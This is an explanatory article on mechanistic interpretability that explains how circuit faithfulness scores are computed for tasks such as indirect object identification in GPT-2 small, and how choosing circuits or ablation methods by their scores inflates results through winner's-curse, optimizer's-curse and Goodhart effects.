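# How Selecting Circuits by Faithfulness Score Can Mislead Interpretability Research

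## What a circuit is and how its faithfulness is scored

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's outputs by how its internal parts work. Much of this research looks for circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers think produce a particular behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. To check a proposed circuit, researchers disable the rest of the network and measure how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full network's output, which gives a faithfulness score. Researchers choose the test, the search method, the circuit's size and which result to publish, so the published score depends on those choices as well as on the network.

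### The model as a graph

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities for the next token, with higher logits giving higher probabilities. Between the input and the logits, attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. An MLP layer processes the information at each position separately.

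*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, the channel that all these components share. Each component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. At any point, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token's vector and everything that earlier layers have added. So a head in the first layer can affect a head in the tenth without going through the layers between.

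This additive structure lets researchers draw the model as a graph. Each node is an attention head or an MLP layer, and each edge carries one component's output to a later component. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Most of these edges (31,320) end at attention heads, because every head has three separate inputs. The query and key determine which positions the head draws on, and the value supplies the content it moves. Of the remaining edges, 1,014 end at MLP layers and 157 at the output.

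A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computational graph, a subset of nodes and edges that connects the input to the output. Researchers define the graph at different levels of detail. Some treat each neuron as a node, and some give a component a separate node at each token position.

### Indirect object identification

The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Its task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject.

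Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. They measured the model's performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A positive difference means that the model favours the right name. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts and favoured the right name in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

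The test also needs corrupted prompts, which keep the form of the sentence but remove the information that determines the answer. Wang and colleagues filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats, so no name is clearly the right answer. Researchers call these ABC prompts. Hanna and colleagues replaced only the second "John" with a third name, which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally probable.

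The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed contains 26 attention heads in seven classes. Three classes do the main work:

- *Duplicate Token Heads* act at the second "John" and signal that this name has occurred before.
- *S-Inhibition Heads* pass that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
- *Name Mover Heads* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

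Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads provide a second way to detect the repetition. Negative Name Mover Heads make the right answer less likely, and Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying when the regular Name Movers are disabled.

### Disabling everything outside the circuit

A subgraph does not run by itself. If a node takes input from an edge that the circuit leaves out, the experimenter has to supply some value in its place, as Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Replacing a signal to remove its information is called ablation, and three kinds of replacement are common.

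Zero ablation, the simplest option, sets the signal to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the signal's usual level as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

Mean ablation replaces the signal with its average over a reference set of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC prompts built from the same template. Averaging removes information that varies between prompts, such as which name a head is passing on, but keeps what is constant, such as the template's grammar.

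Resample ablation replaces a component's signal with the one that component produces on a corrupted prompt. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) repeats an argument from earlier work in favour of this method, which is that components then take only values that the model really produces.

Researchers can apply any of the three ablation methods to nodes or to edges. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes only what one chosen component receives, so a head can send its true output to one destination and a replacement to another (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*).

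With these pieces in place, a single measurement by resample ablation of edges goes as follows.

1. Run the full model on the clean prompt ("When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for") and record the logits of "Mary" and "John".
2. Run the full model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every component.
3. Run the clean prompt again. At each node, add up the inputs, using the sender's current output for edges in the circuit and the stored corrupted output for all other edges.
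4. Record the two logits at the end and compare them with those from step 1.

Hanna and colleagues write step 3 as a formula. Let *i* be 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 for any other, let *z* be the sender's output in the current run, and let *z′* be its stored output from the corrupted run. Then

input to a node = sum over incoming edges of [ *i* · *z* + (1 − *i*) · *z′* ]

The sender's current output *z* may differ from its output in the clean run, because some of the sender's inputs may be corrupted. The procedure reproduces the clean run exactly if the circuit contains every edge, and the corrupted run if it contains none. Researchers repeat the measurement over many prompts to see where a proposed circuit falls between these two extremes.

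Wang and colleagues' own test was slightly different. They applied mean ablation to nodes, and only to attention heads. They left the MLP layers in place, although knocking out all of them after the first layer destroys the model's ability to do the task.

### From outputs to a score

Write F(M) for the full model's average logit difference, F(C) for the circuit's, and F(∅) for the average when everything is ablated (the empty circuit). The simplest score is the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers:

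logit difference recovered = F(C) / F(M)

Mueller and colleagues, like Hanna and colleagues, subtract the empty circuit's result first, so that a circuit which adds nothing scores exactly 0:

normalised logit difference recovered = ( F(C) − F(∅) ) / ( F(M) − F(∅) )

On both scales, a score of 1, or 100%, means that the circuit and the model have the same average logit difference. Scores can exceed 1 when a circuit omits components that lower the right answer's logit, such as the Negative Name Movers in IOI. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a circuit of 189 heads that outperforms the intact model on its task. Scores can also be negative, when the circuit favours the wrong name.

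The logit difference involves only two tokens. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output. If the model gives token *t* the probability p(*t*) and the circuit gives it q(*t*), then on one prompt

KL divergence = sum over all tokens *t* of p(*t*) · log( p(*t*) / q(*t*) )

and the score is the average over prompts. Identical outputs give 0, larger numbers mean a worse match, and there is no upper limit. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this measure both to search for circuits and to evaluate them. It suits any task, because nobody has to name a right and a wrong answer beforehand.

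Circuit error, a formula in Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, compares only the final answers:

circuit error = prompts on which circuit and model answer differently / all prompts

The circuit's answer is compared with the model's answer, even when the model is wrong. An answer can be the highest-scoring token in the whole vocabulary or in a short list of candidates. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measures the same kind of agreement on IOI with only the two names as candidates.

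An example with invented numbers shows the four scores side by side. Suppose the test has four IOI prompts, with these logit differences:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Everything ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

The circuit recovers 2.7 / 3.0, or 90%, of the logit difference. After normalisation it recovers (2.7 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5), or 88%. On prompt 4 the model picks the right name and the circuit picks the wrong one, so the circuit error is one in four, or 25%.

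If the two names are the only possible tokens, the model gives the right name a probability of 0.62 on prompt 4 and the circuit gives it 0.45. The KL divergence on that prompt is then 0.62 · log(0.62/0.45) + 0.38 · log(0.38/0.55), which is about 0.060 with natural logarithms. The other three prompts have KL divergences between 0.002 and 0.003, so the average over all four is about 0.017. Prompt 4, where the answer changed, accounts for nearly all of the KL divergence, but for 0.7 of the 1.2 by which the circuit's total logit difference falls short of the model's.

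The best score to use depends partly on the stage of the work. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) generally recommends continuous measures such as the logit difference, especially for exploration, because they give partial credit to a component that moves the output only some of the way. It says accuracy can work well for confirming a finished hypothesis, when the aim is to check whether the answer is right. In practice the scores often move together. Méloux and colleagues, for example, found that KL divergence and circuit error were highly correlated in all their experiments.

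### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues did not rest their case on one number. They set three criteria, all in terms of F, the average logit difference.

*Faithfulness* means that the circuit performs the task about as well as the whole model, so the gap |F(M) − F(C)| is small. For the IOI circuit, the gap was 0.46 and the full model's value was 3.56. The gap is 13% of the full model's value, so the circuit is usually said to achieve 87% of the model's performance.

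*Completeness* means that the circuit contains all the nodes the model uses for the task. Wang and colleagues motivate it with a model that has two identical sub-circuits and gives the right answer if either one works. Either sub-circuit alone is perfectly faithful, yet an explanation that mentions only one has left out half of the mechanism. The difference shows up under damage. Disable the sub-circuit that the explanation mentions, and nothing remains of the explanation, while the model carries on with the other. Formally, for every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

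|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the Backup Name Movers took over. A simpler circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers had a faithfulness gap of just 0.1, narrower than the full circuit's, but it failed the completeness test easily.

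Nobody can check every subset, since 26 heads have about 67 million. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the incompleteness scores stayed small. They then searched step by step for the most damaging subsets and found scores as high as 3.09, close to the model's entire logit difference. They concluded that the circuit did not pass the hardest version of their test. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) later added eight heads to an incomplete IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

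Many later studies use a check that takes less compute. They remove the circuit from the model and test whether the rest can still do the task. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses this check. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats completeness as necessity, and counts a circuit as necessary if removing it brings accuracy close to zero.

*Minimality* means that the circuit contains no irrelevant nodes. For every node *v* in the circuit there should be some set K of other circuit nodes such that, once K is gone, removing *v* as well makes a large difference:

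|F(C without K and *v*) − F(C without K)| is large

The set K is needed because a backup head looks useless until the head it backs up is missing. Every head in the IOI circuit passed, though for some the change was as small as 1% of the original logit difference.

Because this definition tests one node at a time, a circuit can satisfy it and still contain a group of nodes that could be removed together. Niels and Iván, researchers in the winter 2023–24 cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, give a toy example in which node A does the task alone and two other nodes always output −1 and +1, which cancel. Removing either of the two spoils the output, so each counts as necessary, but removing both changes nothing. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) therefore distinguishes local minimality, where removing any single component makes the circuit unfaithful, from cardinal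 minimality, where no smaller faithful circuit exists.

### Why size has to count

The whole model is a subgraph of itself. Its faithfulness gap as a circuit is zero, and its incompleteness score is zero for every K, because both sides of the comparison are the same network. Miller and colleagues note that the entire network is trivially optimal on both criteria. But it explains nothing, because a circuit is meant to replace something too large to understand with something smaller.

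A faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sparser circuits tend to be less faithful. Researchers balance sparsity and faithfulness differently. Hanna and colleagues, for example, looked for circuits that contain 1–2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of the model's performance.

Mueller and colleagues compare search methods rather than single circuits, so they use each method to find circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot the normalised score against size. The area under that curve is larger for methods that find high-performing circuits at small sizes. A second measure, for which lower is better, is the area between the curve and the line at 1. It increases with any departure from the model's own behaviour, including when a circuit outperforms the model.

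### From a model to a published circuit

Between a trained model and a circuit in a paper lies a series of decisions. The IOI study shows them in order.

| Decision | In the IOI study |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Ending the sentence with the indirect object |
| Prompts | 15 templates with random names, places and objects |
| Measure of performance | Average logit difference between the two names |
| Graph | Attention heads at particular token positions, with MLP layers left intact |
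| Search | By hand, backwards from the output, swapping in signals from ABC prompts along chosen paths |
| Cut-off | For the Backup Name Movers, eight heads with an effect above 2% |
| Test | Mean ablation, over ABC prompts, of the heads outside the circuit |
| Result | 87% of the logit difference, with completeness and minimality tests |

Wang and colleagues call the choice of the eight backup heads arbitrary and say it does not change the circuit's behaviour much.

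Researchers now often use algorithms to search for circuits, and Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, offer thirteen in one software library. A typical algorithm estimates the importance of each edge on each prompt, averages over prompts, and keeps the edges that score above a threshold. Méloux and colleagues therefore describe the circuit as a product of the whole estimation procedure, including the prompts and settings, and not of the model alone. Testing the circuit involves further choices. Miller and colleagues list six for the ablation: how fine the graph is, whether to ablate nodes or edges, what value to substitute, at which token positions, whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it in a corrupted run, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Researchers must also choose how to measure performance.

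*MechRL* (2026) describes a process in which researchers choose the behaviour, prompts, measure and graph once, and repeat only the search for edges. In the earlier account by Conmy and colleagues, drawn from several studies up to 2023, researchers repeat all the steps with a slightly different dataset or graph until the explanation satisfies them.

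## Why the best of many scores is too high

Researchers who repeat the search with different prompts, methods or sizes get several circuits, and they tend to publish the one with the best score. That score usually overstates how faithful the circuit is. Every score depends partly on luck in which prompts the researcher happened to use, and the circuit with the best score probably benefited from this luck more than most. Scores also depend on quirks of the test, and searching for high scores favours circuits that benefit from those quirks.

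### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". This is now called Goodhart's law, and people apply it to any measure that stops tracking the goal when someone selects or optimises for it. With circuits, the measure is the faithfulness score, and the goal is a correct account of how the model produces the behaviour.

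Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because an imperfect measure equals the goal plus some error, so a very high score usually reflects both real merit and a favourable error. If a researcher scores twenty circuits on 100 prompts, those prompts probably happened to suit the highest-scoring circuit. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any imperfect measure.

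*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. A circuit that recovers more of the logit difference is closer to the model only until its score reaches 1, and beyond that a higher score means that it is further away. Miller and colleagues found a median score well above 1 for the IOI circuit when they ablated edges and kept to the token positions that the circuit specifies. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), on a competition in finding circuits, suggests that researchers who want to explain a model's full algorithm use Mueller and colleagues' measure, the area between the score curve and 1. This measure penalises circuits that score above 1.

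*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure without affecting the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes students' grades without teaching them anything. Changing the ablation can similarly raise a circuit's score without improving the circuit. The IOI circuit scored substantially higher when Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes, and its score rose steadily as they averaged over more ABC prompts for mean ablation. A researcher could have good reasons for either change, but the circuit explained GPT-2 small equally well throughout.

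*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with different goals. For example, a reader wants a correct explanation, while an author wants a publication and reports whichever of several tests gives the highest score. Regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart effects occur even when everyone wants the right answer.

### The winner's curse

In simple cases, the regressional effect has an exact size. Suppose a researcher compares *n* circuits that all have the same true score T, meaning the score they would get on an unlimited supply of similar prompts. On a limited sample, circuit *i* scores

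score of circuit *i* = T + *s* · *z*ᵢ

where *s* is the standard deviation of the measurement noise and *z*ᵢ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Since T and *s* are the same for every circuit, the circuit with the largest *z* wins. If the draws are independent,

expected best score = T + *s* · m(*n*)

where m(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws. With a true score of 0.80, noise of 0.04 and 20 circuits, m(20) is 1.87, and the best score averages 0.80 + 0.04 × 1.87, or about 0.875. This excess is the winner's curse.

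| Circuits compared | m(*n*) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.834 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.862 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.875 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.900 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.930 |

The excess grows more and more slowly as the number of circuits increases. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an upper bound for m(*n*), the square root of 2 · ln(*n*). More than half of the inflation at 1,000 circuits is already present at 20, so even a modest search can inflate the best score considerably.

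Noise of 0.04 is realistic for a small test. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's scores on individual prompts had an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the results) of up to 50 percentage points. For a normal distribution, a range of 50 points means a standard deviation of about 37 points. Averaging over N prompts divides the standard deviation by the square root of N, so 100 prompts would leave noise of about 3.7 points, or 0.037. But a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, and such outliers can make an average of per-prompt percentages much noisier. Wang and colleagues limited this problem by averaging the logit differences before dividing.

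To correct a published score, a reader needs to know both the noise and the number of candidates. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers seldom report uncertainty estimates for their circuits.

The calculation above treats the circuits' errors as independent, but researchers usually score all candidates on the same prompts, and the candidates often share many edges. A prompt that is hard for one circuit is then likely to be hard for the others. If any two circuits' errors have a correlation of *r*, each error splits into a part common to all the circuits and a part of its own. The common part moves every score equally, so it does not affect which circuit wins and averages out to zero. Only the separate part inflates the best score:

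excess = *s* · √(1 − *r*) · m(*n*)

With a correlation of 0.75, the square root is 0.5, so the excess halves and the best of 20 circuits averages about 0.837 instead of 0.875.

A discovery method also performs selection when it chooses which edges to keep. Some of those edges have high importance estimates because of the particular prompts used in the search. If the researcher scores the finished circuit on the same prompts, its score can be too high even if nobody tested any other circuit.

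### When some circuits really are better

Real candidates differ in quality, so a high score is partly deserved. But *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option's estimate is still too high on average, even when every estimate is unbiased before selection. The paper discusses business decisions, where an executive picks the project with the highest estimated value and is later disappointed.

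Let W be the circuit with the highest score and B the circuit that is truly best. W's score is at least as high as B's score, which on average equals B's true value, and B's true value is at least as high as W's. On average, therefore, W's score is at least as high as its true value, and it is strictly higher whenever noise can change the winner. This holds for any distribution of noise. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality and relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

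The excess shrinks as the true values move apart, because noise then has less influence on which candidate wins. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice between three options, but an error in their code made the excess shrink too quickly. In the corrected figures, from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, the excess is 0.85 standard deviations of noise when the three options are equally good, 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart, even though the best option then wins 92% of the time.

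Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to combine each estimate with what one knows about the candidates in general. Suppose the candidates' true scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation *t*, and the noise is again normal with standard deviation *s*. The best guess at a circuit's true score is then

adjusted score = μ + [ *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²) ] · (observed score − μ)

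The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls every score towards the mean. With a mean of 0.80, a true spread of 0.03 and noise of 0.04, the fraction is 0.03² / (0.03² + 0.04²), or 0.36. An observed score of 0.90 is 0.10 above the mean, so the adjusted score is 0.80 + 0.36 × 0.10, or 0.836. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.024.

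The number of candidates is not in this formula, but it affects the result through the observed score. True spread and noise together give the scores a standard deviation of 0.05, so the best of 20 circuits would score about 0.893 on average. An observed 0.90 is therefore ordinary for the best of 20, and most of its lead over the average circuit is luck.

Shrinkage can also change which circuit ranks first. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an introduction for general readers, quotes Smith and Winkler's advice to choose by the adjusted values. Suppose one circuit scores 0.90 on 100 prompts and another scores 0.88 on 1,000. If the noise is 0.04 for the first, it is about 0.013 for the second. The second circuit's adjusted score is then about 0.868, which is higher than the first's, so it is the better choice despite its lower raw score.

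The formula only works if its inputs are right. A researcher can estimate the noise by resampling prompts, and the mean and true spread from the scores of all the candidates, including those that lost. Readers can't do this if a paper reports only its winner. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, finds that the best correction also depends on what the decision-maker wants to know, such as the winner's value or how far the chosen option falls short of the best one.

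### Selecting on a systematic gap

So far, the true score has meant the score on unlimited prompts. If only noise separates the observed score from this value, fresh prompts solve the problem. The noise on new prompts is independent of the noise that picked the winner, so the new score is right on average. But the score on unlimited prompts may itself differ from what the researcher wants to know:

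score = target + bias(circuit)

The target is how well the circuit accounts for the model's behaviour, on the same scale as the score. The bias is how much the test overrates or underrates that particular circuit. For example, leaving the Negative Name Movers out of the IOI circuit raises the logit difference on both old and new prompts. The signals that ablation substitutes for the rest of the model may also raise some circuits' scores more than others'.

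*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) separates noise from bias in the same way for policies that researchers choose and evaluate with statistical models. One of its examples works like a drug whose benefit rises in proportion to the dose, then falls steeply to zero just before the maximum dose. If the peak is at 99% of the maximum dose and an analyst fits a straight line through zero to unlimited, noise-free data, the line fits very well overall, with a mean squared error of about 0.3% of the squared peak benefit. But the line is highest at the maximum dose, where it predicts 99.5% of the peak benefit and the real benefit is zero. A second analyst with new data would fit the same line and wrongly confirm the prediction.

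Bastani and colleagues also simulated placing refugees in cities, using data in which no placement policy could raise employment above the level of random assignment. The usual evaluation method still showed gains of around 60%, because the optimisation had selected the combinations of person and city for which the model's predictions were too high.

A search for circuits can do the same, even if the bias averages zero over all candidates. There are more than 10⁷⁸⁰ ways to choose 1% of GPT-2 small's edges. With so many candidates, some are likely to have a large positive bias, and an algorithm that maximises the score will favour them.

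The shrinkage formula shows how much of a high score the bias could explain. Suppose that targets vary between circuits with a standard deviation of 0.03 around a mean of 0.80, and that biases vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.04 around zero. A circuit that scores 0.90 then has an expected target of 0.836, exactly as with noise of the same size. The difference appears on retesting:

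| What separates score from target | First score | Expected score on fresh prompts | Expected target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| Bias of 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.836 |

With bias, the circuit passes the retest even though its score is still 0.064 too high. Shrinkage could correct this on average, but only if the researcher knew how much the bias varies. Learning that requires a separate measure of the target, however many scores the researcher has from the same test. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such a measure to show that a faithfulness score can rank the worse of two equally large circuits higher, sometimes on held-out prompts as well.

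### Many prompts from few templates

Whether noise or bias matters more depends largely on the number of prompts. Templates make prompts easy to generate, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) had about 10,000 for each task in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. If 100 prompts leave noise of 0.04, then 10,000 leave 0.004, and the top scorer among 20 equally good circuits exceeds its true score by less than 0.01. More prompts don't reduce the bias, so when prompts are plentiful it should be the main problem, unless the test is almost unbiased. Noise remains a serious concern for studies that use a hundred prompts or so, particularly if they compare many circuits.

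Templates can also create a gap of their own. A researcher who wants to explain how a model identifies indirect objects in general, but tests it on 15 sentence patterns, has a large sample of names and a small sample of sentences. If a circuit's score varies both between K templates and between prompts within a template, and the N prompts are spread evenly, then

variance of the average score = (variance between templates) / K + (variance within templates) / N

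Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.10 between templates and 0.40 within them. With 15 templates and 10,000 prompts, the between-template part contributes a standard deviation of 0.026 and the within-template part 0.004. New prompts from the same 15 templates would repeat almost all of the error, so it behaves like a bias until someone writes new templates.

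Wu and colleagues found evidence that templates matter this much. They identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject–verb agreement, the task of choosing a verb form that matches a singular or plural noun. They compared the circuits by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also differed between templates for IOI and for a task about comparing years, both in GPT-2 small and in another small model, Pythia-160M. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that researchers can find one comprehensive circuit for it. A circuit that scores well on 10,000 prompts from 15 templates could still fail on a new template.

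## Choosing how the circuit is tested

With the prompts and the circuit fixed, a researcher still has to decide how to disable the rest of the model and how to turn the outputs into a score. Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit in several reasonable ways, and some gave scores above 100% while others gave scores below 0%. Most of these differences come from how the circuit was tested rather than from chance, so new prompts would not remove them.

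### Six choices

The table gives the main options for the six ablation choices that Miller and colleagues list.

| Choice | Options | In the IOI study |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Attention heads and MLP layers; separate query, key and value inputs; single neurons; learned combinations of neurons | Attention heads |
| Component type | Nodes, edges or branches | Nodes |
| Ablation value | Zero, mean, resampled signal or random noise | Mean |
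| Token positions | All positions, or only particular ones | Particular ones |
| Direction | Destroy the signal in a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run | Destroy |
| Set | The circuit, or everything else | Everything else |

A branch is a complete path from the input to the output. Ablating branches is the most precise option, but it is often impractical because the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of layers.

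Direction and set together determine what a good result looks like. If a researcher runs a clean prompt and ablates everything outside the circuit, a good circuit preserves the model's performance. If the researcher ablates the circuit instead, performance should collapse. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit's clean signals should bring performance back, but this test is more lenient than ablating the rest of a clean run because the restored signals can travel from the circuit's nodes along edges that the circuit does not include.

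Miller and colleagues compared seven studies from 2020 to 2023, and no two made all six choices the same way. Conmy and colleagues, for example, resampled edges at every token position, so their scores can't be compared directly with the IOI study's, even when both are called faithfulness.

### One circuit, many scores

The IOI circuit's original score was 87%. Miller and colleagues changed the component type, the ablation value and the token positions, and all three mattered:

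- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score, to a median well over 100% at the token positions that the circuit specifies.
- Resampling from ABC prompts gave lower scores than averaging over them. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Ablating at every token position gave consistently lower scores than keeping to the positions in the circuit.

The circuit also scored higher when the repeated name came first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John…") than when it came second ("When Mary and John went to the store, John…"). A test set with more prompts of the first kind would therefore give the same circuit a higher score.

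The median above 100% is the most troubling of these results. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, and in the test that most closely matches this hypothesis, the circuit outperforms the model it is meant to explain. The original test was looser, since ablating nodes leaves every connection between the remaining heads in place, including those the hypothesis omits. It is hard to predict whether keeping extra connections will raise or lower the score. On a copying task, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that keeping all of a component's outgoing edges, instead of only the selected ones, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

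The three choices in the list give eight possible tests. A researcher could run all eight, publish only the score closest to 100%, and defend that test on its own merits. Readers would not know about the other seven.

Two more circuits in Miller and colleagues' study were just as sensitive. One, in a small four-layer model, predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. It did much better under mean ablation of edges than under resample ablation. The other, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Under resample ablation it never named the right sport, although guessing would be right a third of the time. The corrupted prompts always named an athlete from a different sport, so the substituted signals pushed the model towards a wrong answer. The researchers who found this circuit only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the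 result does not refute them.

Zhang and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison in 2026 with normalised scores. They used mean, resample and optimal ablation. Optimal ablation replaces activations with constants trained to keep the output close to the full model's. Edge Pruning and EAP-IG are algorithms that search for circuits.

| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
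| IOI, Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Python documentation, found by hand | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Python documentation, EAP-IG | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

Zhang and colleagues scored each circuit on at least 10,000 prompts, so chance can't explain gaps of this size. No single ablation method always gives the highest scores, and the ranking of the circuits also changes with the method. The handmade IOI circuit's score of 0.956 can't be compared with the original 87%, because Zhang and colleagues subtract the empty circuit's result.

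### The order of averaging

The calculation after the ablation leaves room for choice too. Suppose there are two prompts, with these logit differences:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 137.5% |

The circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt, but it scores 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%, under Wang and colleagues' method, which averages first and then divides. Dividing first and then averaging gives 137.5%.

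The two methods differ because they weight the prompts differently. Let *m*ᵢ be the model's logit difference on prompt *i*, and *r*ᵢ the share that the circuit recovers. Then

ratio of averages = sum of *m*ᵢ · *r*ᵢ / sum of *m*ᵢ

The ratio of averages weights each prompt's share by the model's own logit difference. In the example, prompt 1 has a weight of 0.8 and prompt 2 a weight of 0.2, and 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 200% is 100%. The average of ratios gives every prompt the same weight, so it is higher whenever the circuit recovers larger shares on prompts where the model's logit difference is small. Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit when they used the average of ratios. It can also be lower, as in the earlier example with four invented prompts, where the ratio of averages was 90% but the average of ratios was only 63%, because the circuit favored the wrong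 name on the prompt where the model's logit difference was smallest.

Dividing first also produces the extreme outliers mentioned earlier, because even a small circuit error becomes a very large percentage when the model's logit difference is close to zero.

Researchers still use both methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts the empty circuit's result, then divides one average by another. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how language models check arithmetic, computes a ratio for each prompt and averages them. Its search starts with the 100 highest-ranked edges and adds 20 at a time until the score is between 99% and 101%. A circuit that recovered 50% on half the prompts and 150% on the other half would fall inside this narrow range.

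Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit's scores should vary little between prompts, because otherwise the circuit is partly a product of very high scores offsetting very low ones. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. Researchers can also measure the gap between the circuit's and the model's logit differences on each prompt and average its size. In the two-prompt example, the average gap is 1, or 40% of the model's average logit difference, even though the ratio of averages is 100%.

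### Scores above 100%

A score of 149% could mean that the circuit is excellent or badly wrong, depending on the researcher's goal. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use the word faithfulness for two goals. If the goal is to find the components that help the model do a task, a higher score is better. If it is to find every component that affects the output, including those that make the right answer less likely, any departure from 100% is an error. Mueller and colleagues found that many studies mix the two goals, for example by searching for all influential components and then rewarding high performance.

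A third approach is to cap the score. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), a study of image models, treats every value above 1 as 1, so that very high scores at some circuit sizes can't make up for low scores at others. But capping also hides how far a circuit overshoots 1. The Edge Pruning circuit that scored 1.486 under mean ablation would get a 1, although it is about as far from the model's average as a circuit that scored 0.514.

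### When the right circuit depends on the ablation

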